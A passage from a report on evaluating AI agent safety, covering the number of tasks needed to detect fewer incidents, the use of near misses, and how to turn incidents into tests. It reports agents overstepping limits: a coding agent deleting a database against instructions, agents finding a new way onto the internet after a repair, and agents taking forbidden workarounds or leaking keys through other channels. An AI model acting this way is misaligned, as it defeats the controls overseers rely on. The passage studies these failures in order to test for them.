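| 10 to 8 | 35 million | 15 years |
| 1 to 0.5 | 46 million | 19 years |

One company could therefore measure a large fall in common incidents, but not a modest one, or any change in the rarest incidents. Together, the 24 companies would produce 4.8 million tasks a month if each had 200,000. They would still need more tasks than the table suggests, because incidents at one company tend to share a cause. For example, a single malicious package might leak 30 keys. The staggered start also increases the number of tasks needed, because it makes the two groups unequal for much of the study.

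Counting near misses would provide more data. If they were 20 times as common as incidents and fell in the same proportion, the study would need only 230,000 tasks per group to detect a halving. But a gate might reduce minor near misses without affecting severe incidents, and staff might report fewer near misses if they feared that a bad record would block their agent. Automatic logs would be more reliable than voluntary reports.

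### Turning an incident into a test

While a large study is running, a company can learn from each incident. To turn the Replit deletion into a test, a tester would start from the logs and build a mock company with a disposable copy of a database. The tester would give the agent an ordinary coding task and a clear instruction not to change the database, then count how often the agent changed it anyway.

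The tester should run the old version of the agent first. If it never deletes the mock database, the test probably doesn't reproduce whatever caused the original failure, and a perfect score from the repaired agent would be weak evidence that the repair worked. Once the old version fails, the tester can vary the wording, the tools and the type of data. The developer should see only some of these variations while fixing the agent, because an agent that passes the unseen ones is less likely to have learned just one example. The company can then run the whole set of tests before every release.

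Passing the test shows that the agent has become less likely to repeat this failure, but not that it will avoid others. Xiao and colleagues' test of self-written safety rules has the same limit, because it counted a new rule as successful if the rule prevented the same incident in future runs.

A repair can also lead the agent to cause the same harm in another way. Lemieux and Abouzeid call this displacement, a term from research on crime prevention, where blocking one route may lead offenders to find another. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, finding a new way onto the internet within days of a repair. Suppose the coding agent leaks 20 keys a month through pull requests, and a repair stops all of them, but the agent then leaks eight a month through its test logs. A test that covers only pull requests would overstate the repair's effect as 20 prevented leaks a month instead of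 12.

Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that such behaviour arises when an agent has a strong goal but its permitted route is blocked. They recommend giving agents achievable goals and an approved way to stop. A tester could therefore keep the blocked goal but vary the rest of the scenario. The agent might be unable to finish because a file is missing, its password has expired, or the task is impossible. The tester would count any forbidden workaround as a failure and an honest report of the problem as a pass. These tests would cover more future failures than a copy of the original incident, but they wouldn't have caught the Instagram flaw, where the assistant faced no obstacle.
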